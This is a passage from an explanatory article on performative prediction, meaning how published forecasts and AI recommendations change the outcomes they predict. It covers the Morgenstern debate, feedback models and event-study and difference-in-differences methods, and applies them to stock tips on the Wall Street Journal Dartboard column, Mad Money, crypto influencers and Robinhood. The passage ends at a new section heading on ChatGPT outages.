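# How AI recommendations change the outcomes they forecast, and how to measure it

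## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast about human affairs can change the events it describes, because people read it and act on it. A published prediction that a share will rise attracts buyers, and their buying can raise the price. A navigation app that shows a clear road sends drivers there, and the road fills. Economists have argued about this effect since the 1920s. It matters more now because AI systems advise huge numbers of people on shares, houses, routes, purchases and votes, and give many of them similar answers.

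The *causal footprint* of a forecast or recommendation is the difference between what happened with it in use and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes that second outcome, the *counterfactual*, because a house sells once, either with an online estimate on display or without one. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction's causal influence on what it predicts *performativity*. Publishing a *self-fulfilling* forecast moves the outcome towards it, and publishing a *self-defeating* forecast moves the outcome away. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of each. A site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A service that predicts light traffic on a route draws drivers to it, which makes the traffic heavier.

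A forecast that changes the outcome isn't necessarily defective. Doctors warn a patient about a coming heart attack in order to prevent it, so the warning succeeds if the heart attack never happens.

### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose a website estimates that a house will sell for 420,000 dollars, and it does. Buyers might have paid that anyway, or they might have paid only 400,000 if the two sides hadn't seen the estimate and settled on it. The estimate is perfectly accurate in either case. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that such effects undermine the usual way of testing a theory by its predictions, because people acting on a prediction can make a false one come true or a correct one fail.

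*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The centre trains a model on its own records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then gives the therapy only to patients with a good predicted outcome. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients were benefiting from it and now die even sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before. Anyone who checked only how well the model separates them would therefore conclude that the deployment had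 succeeded, even though it had harmed patients.

Acting on a forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating the patients a model flags as likely to have a heart attack, and the treatment works, many of those patients stay well and the model's measured accuracy falls.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that researchers can tell from the direction of a change in accuracy whether deploying a model did harm, provided that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the mix of patients stayed the same, and the model sorts patients by a single yes-or-no feature. They also prove that a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has changed nothing. Both results require knowledge of what happened before deployment, so a single accuracy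 score from after deployment is not enough to support either.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates prophecies that change the outcome from prophecies that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw care because of a grim prognosis, and the patient dies but would have died under full care too, the prognosis did not affect survival. In the hospital's records, the case looks exactly like one where the patient died because doctors acted on the prognosis.

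### Morgenstern's objection and the 1954 reply

Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. In a 1928 thesis, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, he argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, so the forecast would fail. Forecasts of natural events did not have this problem. Allowing for the reaction did not seem to help the forecaster either. Morgenstern gave the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out, Holmes can work out that he will, and the reasoning continues without end.

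In *Forecasting the Depression*, Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986) repeat a story that W. L. Crum told graduate students at Harvard. In it, an assistant at the Harvard Economic Service, which sold business forecasts by subscription, noticed in the summer of 1929 that the service's charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason for one in the state of business and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could itself damage the markets, so he kept it out of print. Fair and colleagues found only mild support for the story in the data. The service's index of speculation fell by more than ten percent between March and June, but two other stock indices from those months show no such fall, and in April and May the service had printed warnings of a recession. If Crum did withhold the forecast, nobody can know what effect publishing it would have had.

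Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Herbert Simon, writing in the same year, replied formally to Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster does not publish, from public ones, which can change events. Simon studied elections, where voters may support the predicted winner or the underdog in response to a forecast. All three accepted that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, and they asked whether some forecast would still come true after that change.

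Their answer was yes, under mild conditions, and the argument is short. Take an outcome that must lie between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and write $R(f)$ for the share that results when a pollster publishes the forecast $f$. If the pollster publishes 0, the result can't be lower than 0, so it is at or above the forecast. If the pollster publishes 1, the result is at or below the forecast. Now raise the forecast gradually from 0 to 1. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then somewhere along the way the result must pass from above the forecast to below it, and at that point the two are equal. A pollster who publishes that number will be right. (For one quantity this is the intermediate value theorem of school calculus. For several at once the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which does the same job in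 more dimensions.)

### A model with one coefficient

The simplest way to put numbers on this is a straight line:

$$y = y_0 + b\,(f - n)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $y_0$ is the outcome without publication, $f$ is the published forecast and $n$ is what people expected beforehand. The *feedback coefficient* $b$ measures how far the outcome moves when the published forecast rises by one unit. A forecast that repeats what everyone already believed has $f = n$ and does nothing. The causal footprint is $y - y_0$, which equals $b(f - n)$. Setting $y$ equal to $f$ and solving gives the forecast that proves correct:

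$$f^* = \frac{y_0 - b\,n}{1 - b}$$

Suppose drivers expect a drive to take 40 minutes, so they all set out, and without a forecast it would take 60. Let $b = -0.5$, so that each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough cars off the road to save half a minute. If a forecaster knows the true counterfactual and publishes 60, the drive will take $60 - 0.5 \times (60 - 40) = 50$ minutes. The forecast is self-defeating and looks ten minutes wrong. A forecast of $(60 + 20)/1.5$, or 53.3 minutes, would score as perfectly accurate, even though publishing it would shorten the drive by 6.7 minutes.

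A forecast can also pull the outcome toward itself. In a hypothetical example, a house would sell for 400,000 dollars without a published estimate, and its seller expects that price. A website then publishes an estimate of 440,000, and $b = 0.5$, because the seller holds out for more and buyers take the figure as a guide. The house sells for $400{,}000 + 0.5 \times 40{,}000 = 420{,}000$ dollars. The estimate was 40,000 too high against the counterfactual, but comparing it with the sale price shows an error of only 20,000. When people's prior expectation was right ($n = y_0$), the visible error is $(1 - b)$ times the true one. It is therefore zero at $b = 1$, however wrong the estimate was, and 1.5 times the true error at $b = -0.5$.

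Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on what people believed beforehand as well as on the sign of $b$. In the drive, where $b$ is negative, publishing 60 pushes the outcome away from 60, but publishing 53.3 lowers the outcome from 60 to 53.3.

Palacio-Vera links the direction of feedback to two kinds of people, "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A population of hermits makes $b$ negative, and one of trackers makes it positive. Most settings where people use AI advice probably contain both. For example, some investors who see a popular share tip will buy, and others will sell to them.

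To calculate $f^*$, the 1954 reply requires a forecaster to know $y_0$, $n$ and $b$, and $b$ depends on how much people believe the forecast. If drivers take the forecast half as seriously, so that $b = -0.25$, the correct forecast rises from 53.3 to 56 minutes, and publishing 53.3 would lead to a drive of 56.7 minutes. Palacio-Vera criticizes the original proof on the same grounds, arguing that the correct forecast differs for every degree of belief, so forecasters may never find the one that applies to them. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) adds that the 1954 papers assume a fixed and certain reaction, whereas a real decision-maker responds strategically and the forecaster can only guess how.

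Continuity can also fail, as in a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing reliably prevents them. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no published probability can be right. In this example, the forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two forecasts, one for infections with distancing and one for infections without it, since neither depends on what the policymakers do. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reached a related conclusion for markets under uncertainty. Even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster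 bases it on a very narrow class of data.

So Morgenstern was wrong that public forecasts must fail. The 1954 reply proves that a correct one often exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. For anyone studying AI advice, the more useful lesson is that the result depends on $b$, which has to be measured.

### Estimating the counterfactual

The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is a poor measure of how much forecasts change outcomes. If a forecaster had perfect foresight and no readers, every outcome would equal its forecast. A one-unit rise in the forecast would go with a one-unit rise in the outcome, so the naive estimate of $b$ would be 1 when the true value is 0. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) formally writes the probability of an outcome as $p^*(x, \hat{y})$, a function of the case's features, $x$, and the prediction it received, $\hat{y}$. To measure the prediction's influence,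 a researcher has to find cases where $\hat{y}$ changed and $x$ did not.

An *event study* looks for such a change in time. It compares outcomes just before and after a dated event with an estimate of what would have happened without it. The event might be the morning a newspaper prints a share tip or the day an app starts to recommend a street. In the common form, the estimate comes from a comparison group that the event did not touch, and the effect $k$ periods after the event is

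$$\text{effect}_k = \left(\bar{Y}^{\,\text{exposed}}_{k} - \bar{Y}^{\,\text{exposed}}_{-1}\right) - \left(\bar{Y}^{\,\text{comparison}}_{k} - \bar{Y}^{\,\text{comparison}}_{-1}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is an average outcome and period $-1$ is the last one before the event. Say the average trip along the recommended street rises from 10 minutes to 14 in the first week, while trips along similar streets rise from 10 to 11 because schools have reopened. The effect in that week is 3 minutes. The researcher then repeats the sum for each later week, which shows whether the effect grows, lasts or fades. (Financial event studies usually replace the comparison group with the return one would expect from the market's movement that day, and call what is left over the abnormal return.)

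The same formula also applies to the weeks before the event, when the effect should be zero because the app had not yet recommended anything. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, treats these early pseudo-effects as a kind of placebo test, which readers can check at a glance on a graph. If the exposed street was already slowing down relative to the other streets, they are a poor comparison.

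A flat line before the event is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Researchers often accept it if the confidence intervals for the earlier periods include zero, a test that noisy data pass easily. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) proposes equivalence testing instead, which requires researchers to show that any earlier difference was smaller than a stated bound. Even two groups that moved together perfectly in the past could have diverged later for reasons unconnected with the event, and no test on earlier data can rule that out.

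The core of this design is *difference-in-differences*, which uses two periods and subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed one. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with adult death rates in US counties. It compares the change from 2013 to 2014 in 978 counties whose states expanded the Medicaid health insurance programme in 2014 with the change in 1,222 counties whose states had not done so by 2019. The method gives the average effect on the exposed units but does not show whether others would have reacted in the same way.

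Effects are harder to estimate when exposure starts at different dates, as when a company launches an app city by city. For years economists analyzed such data with a standard regression called two-way fixed effects, which gives every unit and every date its own baseline. Baker and colleagues warn that when effects vary, this regression can yield estimates of the wrong size and even the wrong sign. It can give some effects a negative weight in its average, so the estimate could in principle be negative even if the effect is positive in every city.

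Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers, comparing the old regression with two newer estimators. The estimated effect changed sign in 14.9 percent of comparisons with one new method and 12.0 percent with the other. Much of that was noise, since the sign changed and the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount in only 3.9 and 2.8 percent of comparisons, respectively. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 40 and 9 percent larger on average. An older study of a staggered launch is therefore worth rechecking, but using the old regression is not enough reason to dismiss it.

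Two other designs do without parallel trends.

An *instrumental variable* changes people's exposure to a forecast and affects the outcome only through that exposure. If a software error adds an average of 20,000 dollars to the published estimates of a random set of houses, and those houses then sell for 10,000 dollars more than the rest, the feedback coefficient is 10,000 / 20,000, or 0.5. Such an error is also a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control that changes exposure almost as if at random. The weak point is the assumption that the error affected prices only through the estimates. If it also moved those houses up the site's search results, extra viewers could account for part of the higher price.

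A *regression discontinuity* design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. If a shop's website puts a "recommended" badge on every product that scores 80 or more, a researcher can compare the sales of products that scored 80 with those that scored 79, because the products are nearly the same apart from the badge. The design relies on sharp thresholds like the one in the Covid-19 example, which leave a forecaster with no correct answer. Its estimate holds only near the cutoff, so it may be a poor guide to the badge's effect on a product that scores 95.

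### Shared causes, anticipation and spillovers

Advice and outcome often have a common cause. A columnist recommends a company because it has just won a large contract, and the share price rises because of the contract. A chatbot that reads the same news as investors will praise the same companies they were about to buy. In the model, $f$ moves together with $y_0$, and the researcher credits the forecast with a rise that would have happened anyway. The best protection is a comparison group that received the same news without the advice. Failing that, researchers can use the two kinds of placebo test listed in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), which repeat the analysis on either an outcome or a population that the event should not affect. If a share tip seems to raise the price of companies in a country where nobody could have read it, something other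 than the tip is raising the price.

If people learn of a forecast before publication, a study that measures from publication can miss part of its effect. Suppose word of a tip leaks two days early, and the price climbs 3 dollars before publication and 2 dollars after. The study will find an effect of 2 dollars and miss most of the rise. In the model, $n$ has drifted up towards $f$ before the forecast appears, so little surprise remains. The usual remedy is to date the event from when people first learned of it, and to check for earlier trends only in the period before that. Baker and colleagues likewise treat an announcement as the start of exposure if the announcement itself changed behaviour. But a price rise before publication might come from a leak, or from the contract that prompted the tip. The two look identical on a graph, so only outside evidence on who knew what, and when, can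 tell them apart.

*Spillovers* are effects of the advice on people or items in the comparison group. Say a shop recommends one kettle, which then sells ten more units a week, all to people who would otherwise have bought the kettle beside it. A study that uses the second kettle as its comparison will find a rise of ten against a fall of ten and report an effect of twenty, even though total kettle sales haven't changed. Spillovers can also hide an effect if the comparison group moves in the same direction as the exposed one. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues state the assumption that there are no spillovers, which in their case means that Medicaid expansion in one county must not affect deaths in the next. That may be a fair simplification for county death rates, but in studies of prices and roads, whether spillovers occur is often the question at issue.

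The same difficulty arises in the mathematics of performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines outcome performativity so that the result for each case depends only on the prediction for that case. A university that predicts which students will fail to graduate and gives those students extra help fits this definition. Car navigation doesn't fit it straightforwardly, because a route shown to one driver changes the journeys of others on the same road.

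This is why a randomised trial, normally the best evidence available, can give a misleading result here. Suppose a motorway takes 40 minutes and a parallel road takes 30. An app tells a random half of its users about the parallel road, and enough of them switch that both roads take 35 minutes. Journey times are now the same for users with and without the tip, so the measured effect is zero, even though the advice has made the motorway five minutes faster and the parallel road five minutes slower. The problem is even clearer with share prices. If half of a broker's clients receive a tip and their buying raises the price by 2 dollars, the other half face the same higher price, so comparing the two groups does not reveal the increase.

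In symbols, let $t_i$ be 1 if user $i$ receives the advice and 0 if not, let $\bar{t}$ be the share of users who receive it, and let the outcome for user $i$ be

$$y_i = a + \beta\, t_i + \gamma\, \bar{t}$$

The difference between the two halves of the trial is $\beta$, the private effect of having the advice. The shared effect $\gamma$ is the same for everybody, so it cancels. But going from no users to all users changes the outcome by $\beta + \gamma$, and for a single market price $\beta$ is zero, so the whole change is $\gamma$. The trial still measures private behaviour well, such as how many clients bought or how many drivers turned off. Estimating the effect on the price or the road from those numbers also requires knowing how the market or the traffic responds.

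The fix is to randomise units large enough to contain the reaction, such as whole cities, or whole days on the same road network. This leaves far fewer units to compare. A trial across 20 cities has 20, where a trial of individual users has perhaps a million, and ordinary differences between cities can easily hide the effect. The reaction can also spread beyond the randomised unit, since investors who buy one share may sell another to pay for it. Researchers outside the company usually can't control who gets the advice, so much of what they know comes from events whose timing they did not choose, such as the publication of a column or a service outage.

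## Stock tips in newspapers, on television and on social media

In the late 1980s the *Wall Street Journal* ran a monthly column that compared stocks recommended by professional analysts with stocks picked at random by throwing darts. The column suits an event study because it appeared on a known date, named only a few companies and reached its readers at the same time. Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The “Dartboard” Column*, found that the professionals' picks earned about 4 percent more than expected in the two days after publication and traded at twice their normal volume.

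Researchers have since studied a television show, tweets about cryptocurrencies and a share-trading app in much the same way. Tips from people have a far longer record than stock picks from chatbots, so studying them is the best way to learn how economists measure a tip's effect on a price.

### Calculating an abnormal return

A stock's return on the day of a tip includes whatever the whole market did that day. The *abnormal return* takes this out. Researchers first choose an *estimation window*, a stretch of ordinary trading before the tip, and use it to fit the *market model*, a straight line relating the stock's return to the market's:

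$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return of stock $i$ on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the market's return, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the noise that the line doesn't explain. Beta ($\beta_i$) is how far the stock tends to move when the market moves by one percent, and alpha ($\alpha_i$) is its average return on a day when the market is flat. The researchers then turn to the *event window*, the days around the tip, and subtract the return that the line predicts:

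$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{mt})$$

One study of the American television show *Mad Money*, summarised by the research site CXO Advisory, used an estimation window from 230 to 30 trading days before each broadcast and an event window from 10 days before to 20 days after. The gap between the windows keeps any excitement about the stock shortly before the broadcast out of the baseline.

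A hypothetical stock has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. On the day a columnist recommends it, the stock rises 3.6 percent and the market rises 0.5 percent. The model predicts a rise of $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ percent, so the abnormal return is 3.0 percent. Over the next ten trading days, the stock's abnormal returns add up to −2.0 percent, so the *cumulative abnormal return*, the running total since the tip, falls to 1.0 percent. Two thirds of the first day's abnormal return has reversed, and the remaining third may reflect true information the columnist gave readers about the company.

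Tips seldom include an exact price, so these studies can't estimate the feedback coefficient. They estimate the causal footprint directly from the stock's abnormal return, which equals the footprint only if nothing else moved the stock that day.

One stock proves little, since a 3 percent move can easily be chance. Suppose the daily noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2.5$ percentage points, and a researcher averages over $N = 100$ independent tips. The standard error of the average cumulative return over $L$ days is

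$$SE = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.25 points for one day and 0.79 for ten. The jump of 3.0 points is twelve standard errors from zero, but the reversal of 2.0 is only about two and a half. The 1.0 percent that remains after eleven days has a standard error of 0.83, so the researcher can't distinguish it from zero. If the same reversal took 50 days, its standard error would be 1.77, almost as large as the reversal itself. Detecting the slow reversal as clearly as the ten-day one would take 500 tips.

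Real tips aren't independent either. Stocks in the same industry share shocks that the market model doesn't remove, and a columnist often recommends several stocks on one day. If the noise in every pair of the 100 tips had a correlation of just 0.05, all these standard errors would be 2.4 times as large, and the ten-day reversal would be about one standard error from zero. Researchers can account for this by clustering standard errors by date, which allows the errors of events on the same date to be correlated. They can also form a *calendar-time portfolio*, which buys each stock after its tip, holds it for a fixed period and counts each day's portfolio return as one observation, however many tips overlap.

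The choice of baseline matters more as the event window lengthens. A stock that rose throughout the estimation window gets a high alpha, so the model predicts that the rise will continue. With an alpha of 0.1 percent a day, ten ordinary days after the tip would show up as an abnormal loss of 1 percent, which looks like a reversal. Some studies avoid this by subtracting from the stock's return the return on a market index, or on a portfolio of companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio (accounting value divided by market value).

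Adding up daily returns can also mislead. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a price that goes from 10 dollars to 11 and back to 10. The daily returns are 10 percent and −9.1 percent, which sum to a gain of 0.9 percent, though anyone who held the stock made nothing. A *buy-and-hold* return compounds the daily returns and gives the correct answer of zero.

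### Information against price pressure

An analyst's newspaper column may reveal something about a company that its share price doesn't yet reflect. If so, the price should jump to a new level and stay there. But readers may also buy only because the analyst recommended the shares. Their buying uses up the shares on offer at the old price and pushes the price up, even if nobody has learned anything about the company. This is *price pressure*, and it should fade once the buying stops.

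A lasting price change suggests that the tip conveyed information, while a reversal suggests buying pressure. In both cases the tip affected the price. A tip that works only through buying pressure is a self-fulfilling forecast for a few days, until the price falls back and the people who bought late have paid for the gains of those who bought early.

The Dartboard picks lost part of their gain within 25 trading days, and Barber and Loeffler attributed the original jump to both naive buying and the analysts' information. If buying pressure contributed to the jump, the most heavily bought picks should show the largest reversals. In an appendix that compares earlier studies, Barber and colleagues report that the Dartboard picks with unusually high trading volume lost 2.2 percent between the second and fifth days and 4.6 percent by the twenty-fifth. These losses are consistent with buying pressure,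 but there were only 39 such picks, and with the noise assumed above, the standard error of their average 24-day return would be about 2 percentage points.

*Mad Money*, a CNBC show on which the former hedge fund manager Jim Cramer recommends stocks every weekday evening, provided many more events to study. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009), in *Market Madness?*, examined his first-time buy recommendations from November 2005 to June 2006. They measured each stock's return from the market's close before the show to its opening the next morning, minus the average for companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio. This abnormal return averaged 3.38 percent over 331 recommendations. It averaged 6.69 percent for stocks in the smallest size group and 0.67 percent for those in the largest, as one would expect if the same amount of buying raises the price of a small stock more than that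 of a large one.

The average cumulative return fell from above 3 percent two days after the show to below 2 percent by the nineteenth day. The published 2012 version of *Market Madness?* reports that the jump reverses over the next few months, most strongly in small stocks that are hard to trade. However, the appendix by Barber and colleagues lists that version's return over the 50 days after the show as statistically insignificant across all the buy tips from July 2005 to February 2009. The clear loss, 6.94 percent, is in the fifth of stocks that had jumped most overnight.

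Sorting stocks by the size of their jump probably exaggerates the reversal. *Overnight Returns and Firm-Specific Investor Sentiment* (Aboody et al., 2018) describes earlier evidence that after a stock has an eventful day, small investors place orders in the evening and push up the next morning's opening price, which then falls back during the day. Some of the stocks with the biggest overnight jumps after Cramer's show may therefore have opened high for other reasons and would have fallen back without it.

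If the jump is a mistake, other traders can profit by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them at the inflated price and buying them back later for less. Engelberg and colleagues found that short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 per thousand shares outstanding on the day after a recommendation. But the fee for borrowing shares also rose, most for the stocks that had jumped furthest, and a volatile stock can keep climbing and ruin the short seller before it falls. The fee and this risk help explain why the mispricing lasted for weeks even though some traders evidently knew about it.

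Tips to sell should put less pressure on prices than tips to buy, because any viewer can buy a stock but few already own it and can sell. The published version of *Market Madness?* found weak price effects from Cramer's sell recommendations. Bolster, Trahan and Venkateswaran (2012), in *How Mad Is Mad Money?*, found that the effect of his buy tips reversed while that of his sell tips persisted, which makes the sell tips look more informative. Avery and Chevalier found similar evidence on a website that collects stock picks from its users. Buying the stocks with disproportionately many positive picks and shorting those with disproportionately many negative ones returned over nine percent a year, nearly all of it from the negative picks. Stocks with positive picks did no better than the market.

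Averages like these mix good tipsters with bad ones. *Finfluencers*, a study of tweet-level data from a stock-picking platform, finds that most financial influencers have no skill or negative skill, while a minority pick stocks well. Some tips may therefore contain real information even if the price moves that follow tips reverse on average.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule isn't fully reliable, even with plenty of data, because a lasting price rise doesn't have to come from information. Ali, in *Does the Mad Money Show cause investors to go madly attentive*, points out that media coverage can raise a firm's value by making more investors aware of the firm. If more people are willing to hold the stock and share its risk, they may accept a lower return, so the price can stay higher even though nobody has learned anything about the firm's profits.

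A change in risk can produce a false reversal. Suppose the tip draws in short-term traders, and the invented stock's beta rises from 1.2 to 1.8. If the market then loses 3 percent over ten days, the stock will lose 5.4 percent. The researcher, still using the old beta, expects a loss of 3.6 percent and records the other 1.8 percentage points as a reversal.

True news can also send a price too high. If the columnist reveals a contract worth 1 percent of the company's value, excited readers might bid the shares up by 3 percent before they settle back to a 1 percent gain. The price follows the same path as the invented stock's, and here the rule sensibly splits the rise into one part information and two parts pressure. But if the company had announced the contract the day before the column, and the shares had already overshot, some of the later fall would have happened without the column. The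 researcher would wrongly attribute that part of the fall to the columnist.

### Stocks that were already in the news

That last case is common because tipsters like stocks that people are already talking about. In a sample of 1,387 *Mad Money* buy recommendations summarised by CXO Advisory, the stocks had earned an abnormal return of 3.6 percent in the 30 days before the show, and then gained 1.9 percent the day after. Professor Dominik Papies says in UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* that social media influencers' picks also beat the market before the recommendation, but lag it afterwards. He calls this a hype cycle, though he adds that most of his regressions find nothing significant.

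A common cause of both the tip and the price movement can produce the same rise and fall as price pressure, even if the tip itself has no effect. The news that prompted the tip raises the price, which later falls as excitement about the news fades.

Engelberg and colleagues dealt with this partly through timing. *Mad Money* airs at 6 p.m. in New York, after the stock exchange has closed but while some electronic trading continues. In those trades, prices jumped between 6 and 7 p.m., while the show was on air, after barely moving in the hours before. Prices also didn't respond while the show was being taped, so there was little sign of leaks from the studio. Company news could explain the jump only if it arrived during that same hour, evening after evening.

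They also searched a news database for other articles about each company in the three days around the show. Once they allowed for company size, other news made no significant difference to the overnight jump, but it made a large difference to what happened afterwards. The average gain on stocks with no other news fell from 3.8 percent initially to 1.1 percent after 50 days, while the gain on those with other news rose from 2.0 percent to 2.7 percent. This is what the rule predicts if the news was informative and the tip was not. Tetlock found more generally that price moves reverse less when public news accompanies them, so the contrast isn't unique to Cramer's picks. A search for articles will also miss rumours.

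The size of the audience offers a separate check, since a company's prospects don't depend on who is watching television. The ratings firm Nielsen estimated that an average of 213,000 people watched the 6 p.m. broadcast. When the number of viewing households with incomes above $60,000 was one standard deviation higher (about 34,000 households), the overnight jump was more than 0.8 percentage points larger. The number of poorer households made no difference, perhaps because they own few shares. The jump was also smaller on days when Cramer recommended more stocks, possibly because the same buyers divided their money among more of them. Wealthy viewers may tune in more on turbulent days, when prices would move more anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the jump came during the broadcast.

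The Dartboard column printed randomly chosen stocks in the same newspaper on the same day as the professionals' picks, which provided a comparison group. Because recent news about the companies had not influenced the random picks, any jump in their prices would show the effect of appearing in the column without an expert's endorsement. *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995) studied both groups and found significant abnormal returns for the professionals' picks on the day of publication and the day after. However, this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the professionals chose stocks that were already about to rise.

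### When prices fall further than they rose

*The Crypto-influencers* (Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) examined about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent influencers about more than 1,600 crypto assets over the two years to December 2022. According to a summary from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where three of the four authors work, the average return was 1.83 percent on the first day and 1.57 percent over two days. Prices fell by 1.02 percent from the second day to the fifth. The average cumulative return was −2.24 percent by day 10 and −6.53 percent by day 30. Pacelli, writing in ProMarket, gives −18.90 percent for day 90.

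Price pressure alone can't explain these losses. When the pressure fades, the price should return to where it would have been without the tweet, but the losses are several times the initial gain. The most likely additional cause is a decline in the overall crypto market. Pacelli describes the figures as buy-and-hold returns and mentions no benchmark, and Bitcoin lost more than half its value in 2022. A token with a beta of 1.2 would lose 6 percent in a month when the crypto market lost 5 percent, even without a tweet. The market decline affects the first-day gain much less, because a 5 percent monthly loss averages only about 0.2 percent a day.

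The tweets may not have caused the first-day gain. The researchers used daily prices, and crypto trades around the clock, so they couldn't separate price changes before a tweet from those after it. If an influencer tweets about a token at noon because it rose all morning, the tweet could seem to have caused the rise. Engelberg and colleagues avoid this problem because *Mad Money* airs at a fixed time in the evening, after the stock market closes.

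Differences between tweets are better evidence of influence than the averages. The rise and fall was larger for smaller tokens, for tweets with buy recommendations, for influencers who called themselves experts, and for experts with many followers. A general market decline wouldn't obviously produce these differences, although popular influencers may prefer tokens nearer the peak of their hype.

Merkley and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up an asset they own and then sell it to their followers. Pacelli allows that the influencers may simply believe prices can only go up. Prices would follow the same path in either case, so telling the two apart would require records of the influencers' own trades.

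### Herding on Robinhood

Researchers who study tips usually can't tell who acted on them. Barber and colleagues started with the buying instead. Until August 2020, Robinhood, a commission-free American share-trading app popular with first-time investors, published how many of its users held each stock. The researchers counted a herding event whenever a stock with at least 100 holders ranked in the top 0.5 percent that day for percentage growth in holders. They found 4,884 such events between May 2018 and August 2020, about nine a day.

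The average stock beat the market by 14 percent on the day of the herding. It trailed the market by 3.5 percent over the next five trading days and by 4.7 percent over the next twenty. Losses were larger after more intense buying. When the number of holders grew by at least 10 percent, the stock lost an average of 1.8 percent over the next month. In the 45 cases where it grew by at least 750 percent, the average loss was 19.6 percent.

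These users, like Cramer, were choosing stocks that had already moved. Most of the 14 percent came at the market's opening, before most of the buying, and stocks that have just jumped often fall back a little anyway. To separate this ordinary reversal from the effect of herding, Barber and colleagues ran a regression of daily returns on recent herding that also included the stock's returns on each of the previous five days. In effect, this compares a herded stock with others that had moved similarly but attracted no herd. The five-day loss was still about 2.6 percent, compared with 2.9 percent when the regression left out those earlier returns. A calendar-time portfolio, used to deal with events whose dates overlapped, lost 0.55 to 0.61 percent a day over a five-day holding period, about the same in total.

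About a third of the stocks had fallen on the day of the herding. When the price had dropped overnight before the users bought, the stock lost a further 1.5 to 2.3 percent over the next five days. This further loss can't be the reversal of an earlier gain. Barber and colleagues suggest that eager buyers had slowed the price's response to bad news, so buying pressure can also delay a fall.

Shares of companies worth less than 1 billion dollars, where buying pressure should have the strongest effect, lost between 3.8 and 4.3 percent in five days. Larger companies showed no detectable loss. The herds were not randomly assigned, however, so Reddit posts or other publicity could have drawn in Robinhood's users and many other investors together. Indeed, 73 percent of the herding events coincided with heavy buying by small investors in general. The reversal is therefore good evidence that crowds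 of small buyers push up prices, but weaker evidence about how much of the increase came from Robinhood.

Barber and colleagues had a sharper test of the app's influence on what people bought. Robinhood displayed a list of 20 "Top Movers", the stocks whose prices had changed most that day in either direction, but left out companies worth less than 300 million dollars. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to compare companies just above this cutoff with companies just below it whose stock prices had moved about as much. In the simplest version, companies above the cutoff gained about 96 more Robinhood holders during the day than those below it. A placebo test at 250 million dollars, where nothing about the list changes, found no significant difference.

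The list contained no advice, but it changed what people bought. It also showed everyone the same few stocks. On an average day, ten stocks made up 35 percent of Robinhood users' net buying, compared with 24 percent for small investors as a whole. A chatbot that suggests the same few stocks to many people could concentrate buying in a similar way.

Barber and colleagues used Robinhood's outages to study trading without the app. On 2 March 2020 it failed for nearly the whole trading day, while customers of other brokers could still trade. In the 50 stocks most popular with Robinhood's users, small investors' share of all trades fell by 5.2 percentage points, more than a third of its usual level. Trading volume that day ranked only twelfth among the 21 days around it, so heavy trading is unlikely to explain both the outage and the drop. The researchers also cite a study by Eaton and others,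 which found that prices were less volatile when Robinhood's users could not trade.

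## What ChatGPT outages reveal about stock trading

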